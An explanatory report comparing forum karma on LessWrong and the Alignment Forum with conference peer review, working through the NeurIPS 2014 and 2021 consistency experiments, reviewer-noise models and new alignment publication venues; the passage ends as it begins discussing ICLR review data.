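# Is forum karma a noisier filter than peer review? What the NeurIPS consistency experiments can and cannot tell us

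## What do a conference decision and a karma score each measure?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers submit papers to academic conferences, where a few reviewers read each submission and a committee accepts or rejects it. They also post on LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Readers there vote posts up or down, and each post displays its karma, the sum of those votes. Both systems act as filters, because researchers without time for every new text read the accepted papers or the posts with high karma.

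Conference peer review involves a good deal of luck. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, measured how much by sending a sample of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers in 2021, compared with 25.9% in 2014. No forum appears to have run a similar experiment with karma.

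The gap matters more in alignment than it would in most sciences, because so much of the work appears on forums first. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a systematic analysis of the field, reports that a substantial portion of the research reaches its audience through the Alignment Forum, and attributes this to a desire for speed and bandwidth. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for volunteer reviewers, a member of the LessWrong team expected people to keep reading most of the ten leading alignment posts of 2021 for many years, and perhaps to build research directions on them.

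### One paper at NeurIPS

Authors remove their names from the paper and submit it by a fixed deadline. The conference then assigns reviewers, usually three or four, using software that compares the submission with each candidate's publications. Many reviewers have their own papers in the same round. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue, point out that a conference can draft reviewers this way because submissions arrive in one batch.

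Each reviewer writes a report before seeing the others. It summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and gives an overall score and a rating of the reviewer's own confidence. After the authors reply, the reviewers read the reply and one another's reports, and may discuss the paper and change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs all this without being bound by the scores and recommends rejection or acceptance as a poster, a spotlight or an oral presentation, in rising order of prestige.

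Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and program chairs run the whole conference. In 2021 area chairs also recorded whether they were sure of each recommendation or whether the paper could move up or down a grade. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that during calibration, the stage that evens out standards across the conference, area chairs often had to change a poster acceptance to a rejection or the reverse. The conference accepted 25.6% of its 9,122 submissions, or about 2,300 papers.

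An acceptance therefore means that about half a dozen people placed a paper above a threshold that one submission in four passes. A paper that barely passed and one that passed easily may both become posters. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that review turns a large amount of expert time into a single bit of public output. That is nearly right, though spotlights and orals add a little more information.

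### One post on LessWrong

An established user's post goes live immediately, under a name or a pseudonym, and voting begins at once. Moderators give a post "Frontpage" status if it is broadly relevant to the site's interests, does not depend on recent events and is written to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, which the home page hides by default.

Two LessWrong posts of equal quality can end up with very different audiences. According to the site's FAQ, the home page ranks recent posts with the formula used by Hacker News, a technology news site, in which karma moves a post up and age moves it down. Early votes therefore keep a post in view for longer, which brings it more voters. About three times a week, the moderators also pick a post for curation and email it to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically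 open the email.

Karma is a sum, not an average, so it depends partly on how many people read a post. If one reader in twenty gives each of two posts a one-point upvote and nobody downvotes either, the post with 400 readers scores 20 and the post with 2,000 readers scores 100, even though readers liked them equally well.

Votes also differ in weight. jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*, a page of the site's wiki last edited in April 2024, lists the values. A normal vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma from their own posts and comments. Since mid-2018 a voter can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, and here the scale stretches much further:

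| Voter's own karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Above 100 karma, members need to very roughly double their karma to gain each further point of strong-vote power. Members decide for themselves how often to use the strong vote, so two members with the same karma can have quite different influence.

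Unequal vote weights reduce the effective number of judges behind a karma score. A post with 20 karma might have normal upvotes from twenty newcomers, or normal upvotes from ten newcomers and a strong upvote worth 10 from one member with 25,000 karma. Survey statisticians calculate how many equally weighted judges an unequal panel is equivalent to as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each vote. The first panel is equivalent to 20 judges, and the second to 20² / (10 × 1² + 10²) = 400 / 110, or about 3.6. Eleven people voted in the second case, but the score is about as exposed to individual whim as one from three or four equally weighted voters. Readers can hover over the score to see the number of votes, but not who cast them or how much weight each one had.

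That calculation assumes that all voters judge equally well, but LessWrong's makers weight votes because they think some voters judge better than others. The FAQ defends the weighting as giving more influence to people who have earned the community's respect and trust. The weighting also protects scores when a popular post brings in many strangers. But it may be circular, because members gain voting power by writing things that earlier voters liked. How worthwhile the weighting is depends on how much better high-karma members judge, which we can't determine from karma itself.

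### What the voters and reviewers have in mind

LessWrong encourages its users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A conference reviewer instead judges roughly whether the work is correct, new and significant enough for the conference. A clear summary of known ideas could therefore deserve a lot of karma and still be rightly rejected by NeurIPS.

Not all voters follow the instruction, either. One commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) described voting according to how much karma a comment ought to display. If two comments both deserved about 10 points, and one stood at 10 and the other at 18, this voter might leave the first alone and strong-downvote the second to bring it down. Such a vote depends on earlier votes as well as on the comment. It is hard to say how common this habit is. Other voters may instead herd, voting in the direction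 of the score they can already see.

A post's karma can also mix appreciation with agreement. The EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community, runs on the same software as LessWrong. According to its manual, readers can vote on a comment twice, once on whether they appreciate it and once on whether they agree with it, and only the first vote changes the author's karma. LessWrong also has a separate agreement vote on comments. Posts have a single score, so a reader who thinks a post is well argued but wrong has to decide which of those judgments to vote on.

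In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, one participant split reviewing into judging whether the research is worth doing and checking its details for flaws. This participant's impression was that forum discussion does a lot of the first and little of the second. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that academic review typically focuses mostly on the details. He also doubted that typical forum commenters know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper. These are impressions from people who know both systems, and nobody in the exchange had counted anything. They are also about written comments, and voting takes even less engagement than commenting.

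### Who votes on the Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team opened a test version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and officially launched it on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum. At launch it had between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at alignment organisations, and the team planned to add new ones slowly. Members can post there directly. Anyone else can post on LessWrong, and a member may then promote the piece to the Alignment Forum. If that happens, its author can also start to earn Alignment Forum karma and vote with it.

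Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so it has two scores, one from specialists and one from everybody. According to LessWrong, when a user with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on such a post, both scores change. This overlap alone will tend to make the two scores agree, so comparing them is not equivalent to the NeurIPS experiment, in which two separate panels judged the same work.

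### New venues between the two

For most of the field's history, alignment researchers who wanted formal review had to submit to a general conference or journal, but AAAI, a long-running AI conference, held a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting. The call for papers, which Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces, covers topics from reward modelling and interpretability to governance. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference devoted to alignment, offered to pay its proceedings reviewers and budgeted for about two and a half reviews per paper.

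The Alignment Journal is the most ambitious of the newcomers. *An alignment journal coming soon* promised fast peer review of foundational work that existing venues serve badly. In a fuller plan published in April 2026, the journal's founders call the pool of conference reviewers "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They find forum feedback uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. They offer no figures, and as founders of a rival they have reason to see faults in existing venues. But if scrutiny follows popularity, as they suggest, a low score may mean that few people looked at the work.

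The Alignment Journal's plan borrows from both filters. Researchers can volunteer to review a paper that interests them, as forum readers in effect do, but an editor decides whom to appoint. Reviewers know who the authors are and earn perhaps $500 to $2,000 per paper. One of them writes a public abstract describing the paper's strengths and caveats, so readers learn more than that it was accepted. In September 2026 the journal announced a board of eight senior editors and began inviting selected authors to submit, with general submissions planned for October. It will not replace the forums soon, because it declines benchmark papers, model evaluations without a theoretical advance, and agenda essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and a good deal of forum writing is one of these.

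### Noise, consistency and validity

Set side by side, the two older systems differ on nearly every point that could affect how repeatable a verdict is.

| | NeurIPS decision | LessWrong karma |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | Usually three or four reviewers, plus an area chair and a senior area chair | However many users care to vote |
| How judges come to a text | The conference assigns them | They choose it themselves |
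| Weight of each judge | At the area chair's discretion | 1 to 16 points, by the voter's karma and type of vote |
| Sight of earlier verdicts | None before the first report, full sight in discussion | The running score is on display |
| Sight of the author's name | None officially, though a public preprint can give it away | Yes |
| Duty to read the work | Yes, with a written report | None |
| Output | Reject, poster, spotlight or oral, by a fixed date | A running total with no closing date |

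A large crowd should average out individual quirks better than four reviewers can, but only if its members judge independently, and seeing the current score can influence how they vote. Whether the crowd's size outweighs that influence is an empirical question, and answering it requires carefully defined terms.

Two thermometers in a 20-degree room both read 24. Their readings match, but both are wrong. A third thermometer reads 17, then 22, then 21 while the room stays at 20. Its average is right, but no single reading is very reliable.

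In this report, noise is how much a verdict would vary if different people from the same pool judged the same work. Consistency is how far two independent runs of the same filter agree. Validity is how closely a filter's verdicts track the merit it is meant to measure. Two thermometers that both read 24 degrees when the true temperature is different are consistent, but their readings are not valid. The NeurIPS experiments measured consistency, so on their own they cannot show whether either committee was right.

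Consistency limits how valid a filter can be. Suppose the scores from two independent runs have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the errors of the two runs are unrelated, standard measurement theory implies that neither run's scores can have a correlation with true merit above √r. That limit is about 0.71 for a filter with r = 0.5, and 0.5 for one with r = 0.25. High consistency does not guarantee high validity, however. If a forum's voters all shared one preference unrelated to merit, r could be close to 1 and validity close to 0.

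A conference can rerun a decision by giving the same paper to new reviewers and chairs, with the same deadline. A forum would have to publish the post again to new readers from the same community, with the score reset to its starting value. The order of the early votes and the size of the audience would differ. To compare the result with a conference's accept or reject, someone would also have to choose when to measure the score and what counts as a pass, such as being in the top quarter of posts after thirty days.

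## What happened when NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice?

NeurIPS reran part of its review process in 2014 and 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses the two experiments as a benchmark for estimates of how often new reviewers would change a conference's verdict. The experiments cover only two years of one conference, so other venues could be more or less consistent.

### The 2014 experiment

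Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs for NeurIPS 2014, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed twice (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They formed two committees by splitting the 1,474 reviewers in half at random and dividing the area chairs by hand so that each committee had experts across the field. Each committee took all 170 papers through the whole review process, with at least three reviewers per paper. Authors received two sets of reviews and wrote two replies. The conference accepted a paper if either committee chose to accept it.

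Four papers dropped out before the end, which left 166.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The disagreement rate is the share of all papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects. Here the rate is (22 + 21) / 166, or 25.9%. Cortes and Lawrence give 25.0% in their main text, but that seems to be a mistake, since their appendix has 0.259. The sample is small, and Huang puts the 95% confidence interval at 19.2% to 32.6%.

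One weakness in the design is that area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, although reviewers did not. The program chairs had asked them not to treat these papers differently, but admit that some may have been a little kinder to them. Each committee accepted between 25% and 26% of the 170 duplicated papers, compared with 23.1% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The 2021 repeat

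The 2021 program chairs changed the design. They made a separate split of reviewers for each paper, instead of splitting the program committee once. They chose 10% of submissions at random, assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and created a copy in the reviewing system. Then they divided the area chairs and reviewers at random between the original and the copy. The two area chairs answered to different senior area chairs, and anyone who joined late to review one version could not review the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account.

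This time nobody on the committees knew that a paper had a duplicate. The chairs gave the copies ID numbers left over from withdrawn abstracts, so that nobody could identify them by their unusually high numbers. Huang estimates from public review data that papers at the 2021 conference usually had four reviewers.

When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration. Authors then withdrew 118 of them. The table below shows the decisions on the remaining 764, with rows for the original and columns for the copy.

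| Original | Copy: oral | Copy: spotlight | Copy: poster | Copy: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Spotlight | 0 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| Poster | 2 | 7 | 74 | 94 | 177 |
| Reject | 0 | 13 | 83 | 462 | 558 |
| Total | 2 | 23 | 170 | 569 | 764 |

If orals, spotlights and posters all count as acceptances, both committees accepted 99 of the 882 papers and disagreed on 203. Neither committee accepted the other 580, which include the 118 that authors withdrew. The disagreement rate is 203 / 882, or 23.0%, and Huang's interval for it is 20.2% to 25.8%.

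Authors withdrew a paper from both committees at once, so the 23.0% disagreement rate counts each withdrawal as an agreement. Excluding withdrawn papers, as Huang does, raises the rate to 26.6% (203 of 764). That is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 25.9% from 2014, when the 166 papers were those that completed the process, and it removes the apparent fall in disagreement. But most of the withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected by both committees, so 23.0% is the better guess for a paper picked at random from those that reached review.

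Authors with duplicated papers also behaved differently, because they had two chances of acceptance. After seeing the first reviews, authors outside the experiment withdrew at a rate 45% higher than authors in it. The chairs had asked for independent replies to the two sets of reviews, but some authors told them they would only write a detailed reply for the version with the better scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the higher-scoring version. The conference accepted only two of those 50, so these cases can explain very few of the 203 disagreements. Smaller differences in effort could have caused more disagreements, but nobody measured them. The chairs think authors' behaviour may also be why committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, on average, but 25.8% of the others.

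In *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence sums up the 2021 outcome as "Broadly the same results" at a conference five times the size. NeurIPS submissions have more than doubled since 2021, reaching 21,575 in 2025 according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

### How 23% and one half describe the same data

The 2014 disagreement rate, about a quarter, was roughly what people had expected. Before the results came out, Cortes predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median forecast on SciCast, a prediction platform, was around 30%. The public reaction centred on another result from the same table, that about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

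The flip rate is the share of accepted papers that a second committee would reject. In 2021, the committees for the originals accepted 206 papers, and the committees for the copies rejected 107 of those (51.9%). The committees for the copies accepted 195, and the committees for the originals rejected 96 of those (49.2%). The combined flip rate was 203 out of 401, or 50.6%. In 2014, it was 43 out of 87, or 49.4%.

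If 100 submissions divided in the 2021 proportions, both committees would accept 11, they would disagree on 23, and both would reject the other 66. The disagreement rate would be 23%. But each committee would accept only about 23 papers, the 11 that both accepted plus about half of the 23 in dispute, so about half of its acceptances would be in dispute. The 66 papers that both rejected lower the disagreement rate but don't affect the flip rate.

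If d is the disagreement rate and a is the average acceptance rate, the flip rate is d / (2a), with the 2 because each disputed paper appears on only one of the two lists of accepted papers. For 2021 that gives 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.506. Given the acceptance rate, the disagreement rate and the flip rate can each be calculated from the other, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence against peer review.

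Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time in 2021 and 17.5% of the time in 2014. Removing the withdrawn papers raises the 2021 figure to 18.0%. Committees that each reject three papers in four will often reject the same paper even if the reviewers have no insight, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are better at spotting bad papers than good ones.

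The flip rate is also uncertain, especially for 2014, because it depends only on the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the uncertainty with a Bayesian model that started with every possible split between "both accept", "one accepts" and "neither accepts" as equally likely, then updated on the actual counts. They concluded that a second committee would keep between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers, so the flip rate could be from 36% to 62%. For 2021, Huang's resampling gives a flip rate of roughly 45% to 57%. "About half" is a fair summary of 2021, but the 2014 data alone would also fit a flip rate not much above a third.

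### Compared with a lottery

Two committees that accepted papers at random would still agree on most of them, because both would reject most papers. If each independently accepts a fraction a, the chance that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is a(1 − a). The reverse is equally likely, so the expected disagreement rate is 2a(1 − a). At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, that is 35.1%.

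Perfect agreement would mean a disagreement rate of 0%, and a lottery would produce about 35%, so the 23.0% that NeurIPS measured is closer to a lottery. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe this as a 35% improvement over chance. The improvement is the same when measured by the flip rate, since a lottery would reject 77.3% of accepted papers on a second draw and the NeurIPS rate of 50.6% is about 35% lower. It is also nearly identical to Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, which was about 0.35 for NeurIPS in 2021.

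The published figures for 2014 use an acceptance rate rounded to 25%, which gives a baseline of 37.5% and an improvement of 31%. The committees actually accepted 26.2% of the 166 papers, which gives an improvement of 33%. Without the withdrawn papers, the 2021 acceptance rate is also 26.2%, and the improvement is 31%. These differences are too small to show a trend.

A disagreement over a borderline paper matters less than one over an excellent paper, and the 2021 data allow a rough estimate of how many disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had marked which decisions could move up or down, and Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to recount the results. They counted a rejection and a poster acceptance as agreement if the acceptance could move down, or if the rejection could move up and the poster wasn't a candidate for a spotlight. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0%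 to 16.0%, removing about 62 of the 203 disputed papers.

That leaves around 140 papers on which the committees had more than a borderline disagreement. The 16.0% figure doesn't show that NeurIPS did twice as well as a lottery, because the 35.1% baseline uses a stricter definition of disagreement. Random committees would also disagree less if borderline cases counted as agreement, and the chairs don't report a baseline for that softer definition. The marks were also somewhat unreliable. Some area chairs changed a recommendation late in the process without updating the mark, and nine papers seem to have ended up rejected but still marked as able to move down.

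### Would a more selective conference be more reliable?

The committees agreed no more about the very best papers than about the rest. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers for orals and spotlights and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the acceptance threshold had been higher or lower, using the area chairs' marks.

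| Acceptance rule | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Lottery | Improvement over lottery | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 8% | 88.9% |
| Reject posters that could move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 25% | 63.2% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Accept rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 35% | 42.7% |

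The paper reports a disagreement rate of 5.8% for orals and spotlights, but its own counts give 48 / 882, or 5.4%. The 5.8% probably comes from 51 / 882, which wrongly counts the three papers on which the committees agreed as disagreements.

Part of the rise in the flip rate is arithmetic. Lawrence's 2015 talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* points out that a highly selective conference has many more papers it could wrongly accept than wrongly reject. Suppose 100 of 2,000 submissions deserve acceptance and a committee judges each paper correctly 95% of the time. It accepts 95 of the deserving papers and 5% of the other 1,900, which is another 95. A second committee that is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes would keep about 90 of the deserving papers and 5 of the undeserving ones, so half of the list would change. If 1,000 papers had deserved acceptance, less than a tenth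 of the list would have changed.

According to the talk, real submissions vary continuously in quality, and the acceptance threshold often falls where papers are most densely clustered. Small differences of opinion can then move many papers across it.

The improvement over a lottery also falls as the conference becomes stricter, from 35% to 25% and then to 8%, so arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a much more selective NeurIPS would be more arbitrary, while accepting more papers might not make it noticeably less so. The evidence for the middle of the range looks reasonably good, but the 8% is less reliable because it depends on three shared papers. The choice of measure also matters a lot when a list is this short. Chance alone would have produced about 0.8 shared papers (29 × 25 / 882), so the committees shared between three and four times as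 many top picks as a lottery would. For all acceptances, the ratio was only about two (99 shared papers, where chance predicts 46).

When one committee made a paper a spotlight, the other rejected it in 26 of 48 cases (54%). For posters, the figure was 177 of 347 (51%), so spotlights fared no better than ordinary acceptances. Orals did better, as the other committee accepted all six as posters, but six papers are too few to establish much. The 2021 chairs suggest that choosing which papers to highlight may be more subjective than scoring them, because it also depends on things like whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

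Ethics flags, which reviewers used to send a paper for an extra ethics review, were also rare, and the committees seldom agreed on them. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with 3 in common.

### Scores, discussion and unanimous committees

An accept or reject decision doesn't show how close a paper was to the acceptance threshold, so the program chairs of both years also compared scores. The committee correlation is the correlation, across papers, between the two committees' mean scores. In 2014 it was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, after Cortes and Lawrence adjusted for reviewers who generally mark generously or harshly. In 2021, without that adjustment, it was 0.575 for the first scores and 0.586 for the final ones. Huang puts the interval for the final figure at 0.54 to 0.63, so the two years are compatible here as well. If the committees'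 errors were unrelated, the √r limit means that a committee's mean score could correlate with true merit at no more than about 0.77.

Agreement between the two committees barely rose, from 0.575 for the first scores to 0.586 for the final ones. In between, reviewers read the authors' reply and one another's reports, and could argue about the paper. If this mostly helped them find out what was true of the paper, the two committees should have moved closer together. Perhaps reviewers changed few scores, or perhaps they moved towards their own colleagues for reasons that the other committee didn't share. The uneven author replies may also have kept the final figure down.

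In the 2014 data, discussion may have slightly improved agreement between the two committees. Cortes and Lawrence tracked the correlation between the committees' scores as reviews came in. It started high, dropped while the chairs were chasing late reviewers, and recovered during the discussion period. But the uncertainty was large enough that they advised caution in interpreting the pattern.

The 2014 committees agreed less about a paper's potential impact than about its overall quality. Reviewers said whether each paper could have a major impact, and the correlation between the two committees' answers was only 0.27. Some of the gap may come from the format, since reviewers had two options for impact and ten for overall quality. Still, the correlation is low for a judgment that conference readers might care about more than most.

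For 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, 12% of all the disagreements, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection. Someone who saw only one set of reviews would have thought the decision was clear. Three or four people can agree by luck, and reviewers can persuade each other in discussion, so unanimity within one committee is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the chairs said when they saw the other reviews

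After the 2021 decisions were out, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The program chairs received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers, but from both committees for only 18.

In 48% of the multiple-choice answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. One area chair called this "noise on the decision frontier", meaning that one committee had perhaps felt a little more generous. In 45% of answers, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right.

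The split between 45% and 7% is hard to take at face value. Leaving the borderline cases aside, one committee had accepted the paper and the other had rejected it. A fair sample of respondents from both sides, weighing the evidence neutrally, should have sided with the other committee about as often as with their own. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions are hard to change once formed, and that different borderline papers appeal to different people. They also mention that the chairs who answered may have been the more diligent ones, whose committees had made better decisions. Too few papers had replies from both sides to tell these explanations apart.

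The written comments also show that the committees sometimes saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work.

The committees seem to have rarely missed the most serious problems. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". The chairs' example was an error in a major result that would be hard to fix. They rejected four papers for fatal flaws, including one that had been on track for a spotlight. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. So a fatal flaw overruled an acceptance in only about 2% of the disagreements.

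The two committees mostly raised different points about the same paper. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the public reviews of 298 duplicated papers into individual claims and match them between the two committees. Only 34.3% of claims had a match, even counting the same point made at a different level of detail, and 11.9% had an exact restatement. General evaluations, such as a complaint that a technique looked incremental, matched more often (40.4%) than concrete points that a reader could check against the paper (30.9%).

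On average, one committee raised 57% of all the issues the two committees found between them. Two equally thorough committees that raised entirely different issues would have scored 50% each. The true overlap may be somewhat higher, because any match the language model missed counted as a difference. The sample also contains only papers that the conference accepted in the end, and committees may well have agreed more about what was wrong with the papers they both rejected.

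Some of the criticisms were also incorrect. Liu and colleagues had the model check the reviewers' claims against the text for 101 of the papers, and it found that the paper clearly contradicted 18.2% of the concrete claims. Some of those reviewers may have been right at the time, because the model checked the final published version, and the authors could have added a missing experiment or citation in response to the reviews.

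## Why do reviewers disagree, and has it changed?

When one reviewer gives a paper a 6 and another gives it an 8, the first may mark every paper harshly or may think less of this one. A conference can correct for harsh marking if it knows how the reviewer scored other papers, but it can correct for a difference of opinion only by asking more people. The chairs of NeurIPS 2014 had to separate the two to compare scores from different reviewers.

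### What goes into a review score

Lawrence modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score that reviewer j gives to paper i. f_i is the paper's quality, which affects every reviewer's score equally. The offset b_j is how generously reviewer j marks in general. The remainder, ε_ij, is reviewer j's own opinion of paper i. Lawrence assumed that each part follows a normal distribution and estimated the three variances by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the actual scores most probable.

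| Part of the score | Variance | Share of raw score | Share after removing the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper quality | 1.28 | 45.9% | 50.2% |
| Reviewer's offset | 0.24 | 8.6% | – |
| Reviewer's own opinion | 1.27 | 45.5% | 49.8% |

Differences in how harshly reviewers mark explain fairly little of their disagreement. On a ten-point scale, the standard deviation is about half a point for reviewers' harshness and about 1.1 points for their individual opinions of a paper. So if two reviewers' scores are two points apart, they probably disagree about the paper rather than just differ in harshness.

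Lawrence's blog post *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) explains how the chairs used the model. They replaced each raw score with an estimate of f + ε, which removes the reviewer's offset but keeps their opinion. About half of the variation in these calibrated scores therefore comes from individual reviewers' opinions.

In this model, "quality" means everything that reviewers of the same paper have in common, including any shared liking for fashionable topics or polished figures. The opinion term could contain differences in taste, expertise, mood or attention, and the model can't be used to distinguish a reviewer who missed a flaw from one who saw it and didn't mind.

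### From one reviewer to a committee

If half of the variation in single calibrated scores comes from the paper, two reviewers' scores for the same paper should correlate at r = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50. Committees should agree better than individuals, because averaging cancels some of the differences of opinion. With k reviewers per committee, the variance due to opinion falls to 1.27 / k, and the correlation between two committees' average scores becomes 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / k).

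Written in terms of r alone, this is the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k judges. When r = 0.50, R is 0.67 for two judges, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent, so it overestimates R if the judges influence each other.

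Given the fitted variances for 2014 and at least three reviewers per paper, the formula predicts a committee correlation of at least 0.75, but the measured correlation was 0.55. The gap is about three times the standard error of 0.065 on the measured figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

With three reviewers per paper, the measured correlation of 0.55 implies r = 0.29, not 0.50. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reached the same value by simulating conference review. To match the 0.55, the simulation needed individual noise with 2.45 times the variance of quality, while the 2014 fit makes the two variances about equal. The paper's appendix mentions this difference and adds that the 2014 papers had about 3.6 reviews each. That widens the mismatch, because the predicted correlation rises to 0.78 and the r implied by the measured one drops to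 about 0.25.

Arbuzov and colleagues also report that Cortes and Lawrence took the fitted variances to be consistent with the correlation of 0.55. Quality accounted for half of each score, which is close to the correlation, but that share describes single reviewers, while the correlation describes averages over several.

The overlap between committees' accepted papers also suggests that the lower value of r is right. In the simulation, which uses r = 0.29, a second committee keeps 50.5% of the papers that the first accepted. This result agrees with both NeurIPS experiments, although Arbuzov and colleagues did not tune the model to match it. If committees' averages had a correlation of 0.75 and each accepted the top quarter, a second committee would keep about 64%, so 36% would flip. The 2014 sample is too small to exclude a flip rate of 36%, but that rate is well below the 2021 range of 45%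 to 57%.

### Why the 2014 figures don't fit together

The calibration could have left some of the offsets in the scores, but this can't explain much. Even if it had removed none of them, the predicted correlation for three reviewers would only fall to 0.72.

The duplicated papers might have been unusually similar in quality, which would make any two judges agree less about how to rank them. But the variance in their quality would have to be about 0.52 instead of 1.28 to bring the prediction down to 0.55. The variance in a random sample of 166 papers should rarely be off by more than about a quarter.

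A better explanation is that reviewers on the same committee agreed for reasons that the other committee didn't share. They may have read one another's reports and moved their scores closer together. Nine papers in ten had only one committee, and for those the model can't separate a committee's shared opinion from the paper's quality, so it would count both as f.

That shared opinion would have to account for about 13% of the variance in a calibrated score. If a single score has a variance of 1, then in the 2014 fit, 0.50 comes from individual opinion and 0.50 from everything a committee's members have in common. The average of three scores then has a variance of 0.50 + 0.50 / 3, or 0.67. For two committees' averages to have a correlation of 0.55, the part common to both committees must be 0.55 × 0.67, or 0.37, which leaves 0.13 for opinion shared within one committee. On this account, a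 bit more than a third of the variance reflects the paper and half reflects individual opinion.

The timing of the calibration casts doubt on this account. Lawrence's post is dated 2 August 2014, before authors had replied to their reviews and before most of the discussion could begin. If the published variances come from those early scores, discussion can't have inflated them much. Reviewers might still have seen each other's reports after submitting their own, or area chairs might have chosen like-minded reviewers, but both are guesses.

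Discussion also can't be the main reason committees disagree. In 2021, the correlation between committees was only 0.575 even for first scores, which reviewers gave before seeing anyone else's. With three or four reviewers per committee, that implies a correlation between individual reviewers (r) of 0.25 to 0.31.

A larger group averages out individual errors but not shared ones. The table compares two cases that both give the measured 0.55 for three reviewers. In one, all the error is individual, while in the other, part of it is shared by everyone in the same run, in the proportions just calculated.

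| Judges in each run | Correlation between runs, all noise individual | Correlation between runs, some noise shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart with three or four judges but lead to very different results with twenty, and a LessWrong post can easily have more than twenty voters. Arbuzov and colleagues make the same point about their own proposal, in which twenty people would rank a short summary of each paper. They write that we can't tell from the 0.55 which kind of noise reviewers have. When they assumed that more of the noise was shared, the proposal's advantage over ordinary review shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

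Their simulation also estimates how r = 0.29 affects individual papers. It defines a paper's true quality as what all readers' judgments of it have in common. A paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% by this measure gets in 74% of the time, and one between the top 10% and the top 25% only 51% of the time. About one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half of submissions. Raising the number of reviews per paper from three to eight would increase the 74% to 90% but take nearly three times as many hours.

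### Nine years of reviews at ICLR

NeurIPS has not repeated its experiment since 2021, so later evidence has to come from ordinary review data. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference of similar standing, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Huang used 134,912 of these reviews, covering 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, to estimate how often a second committee would have decided differently.

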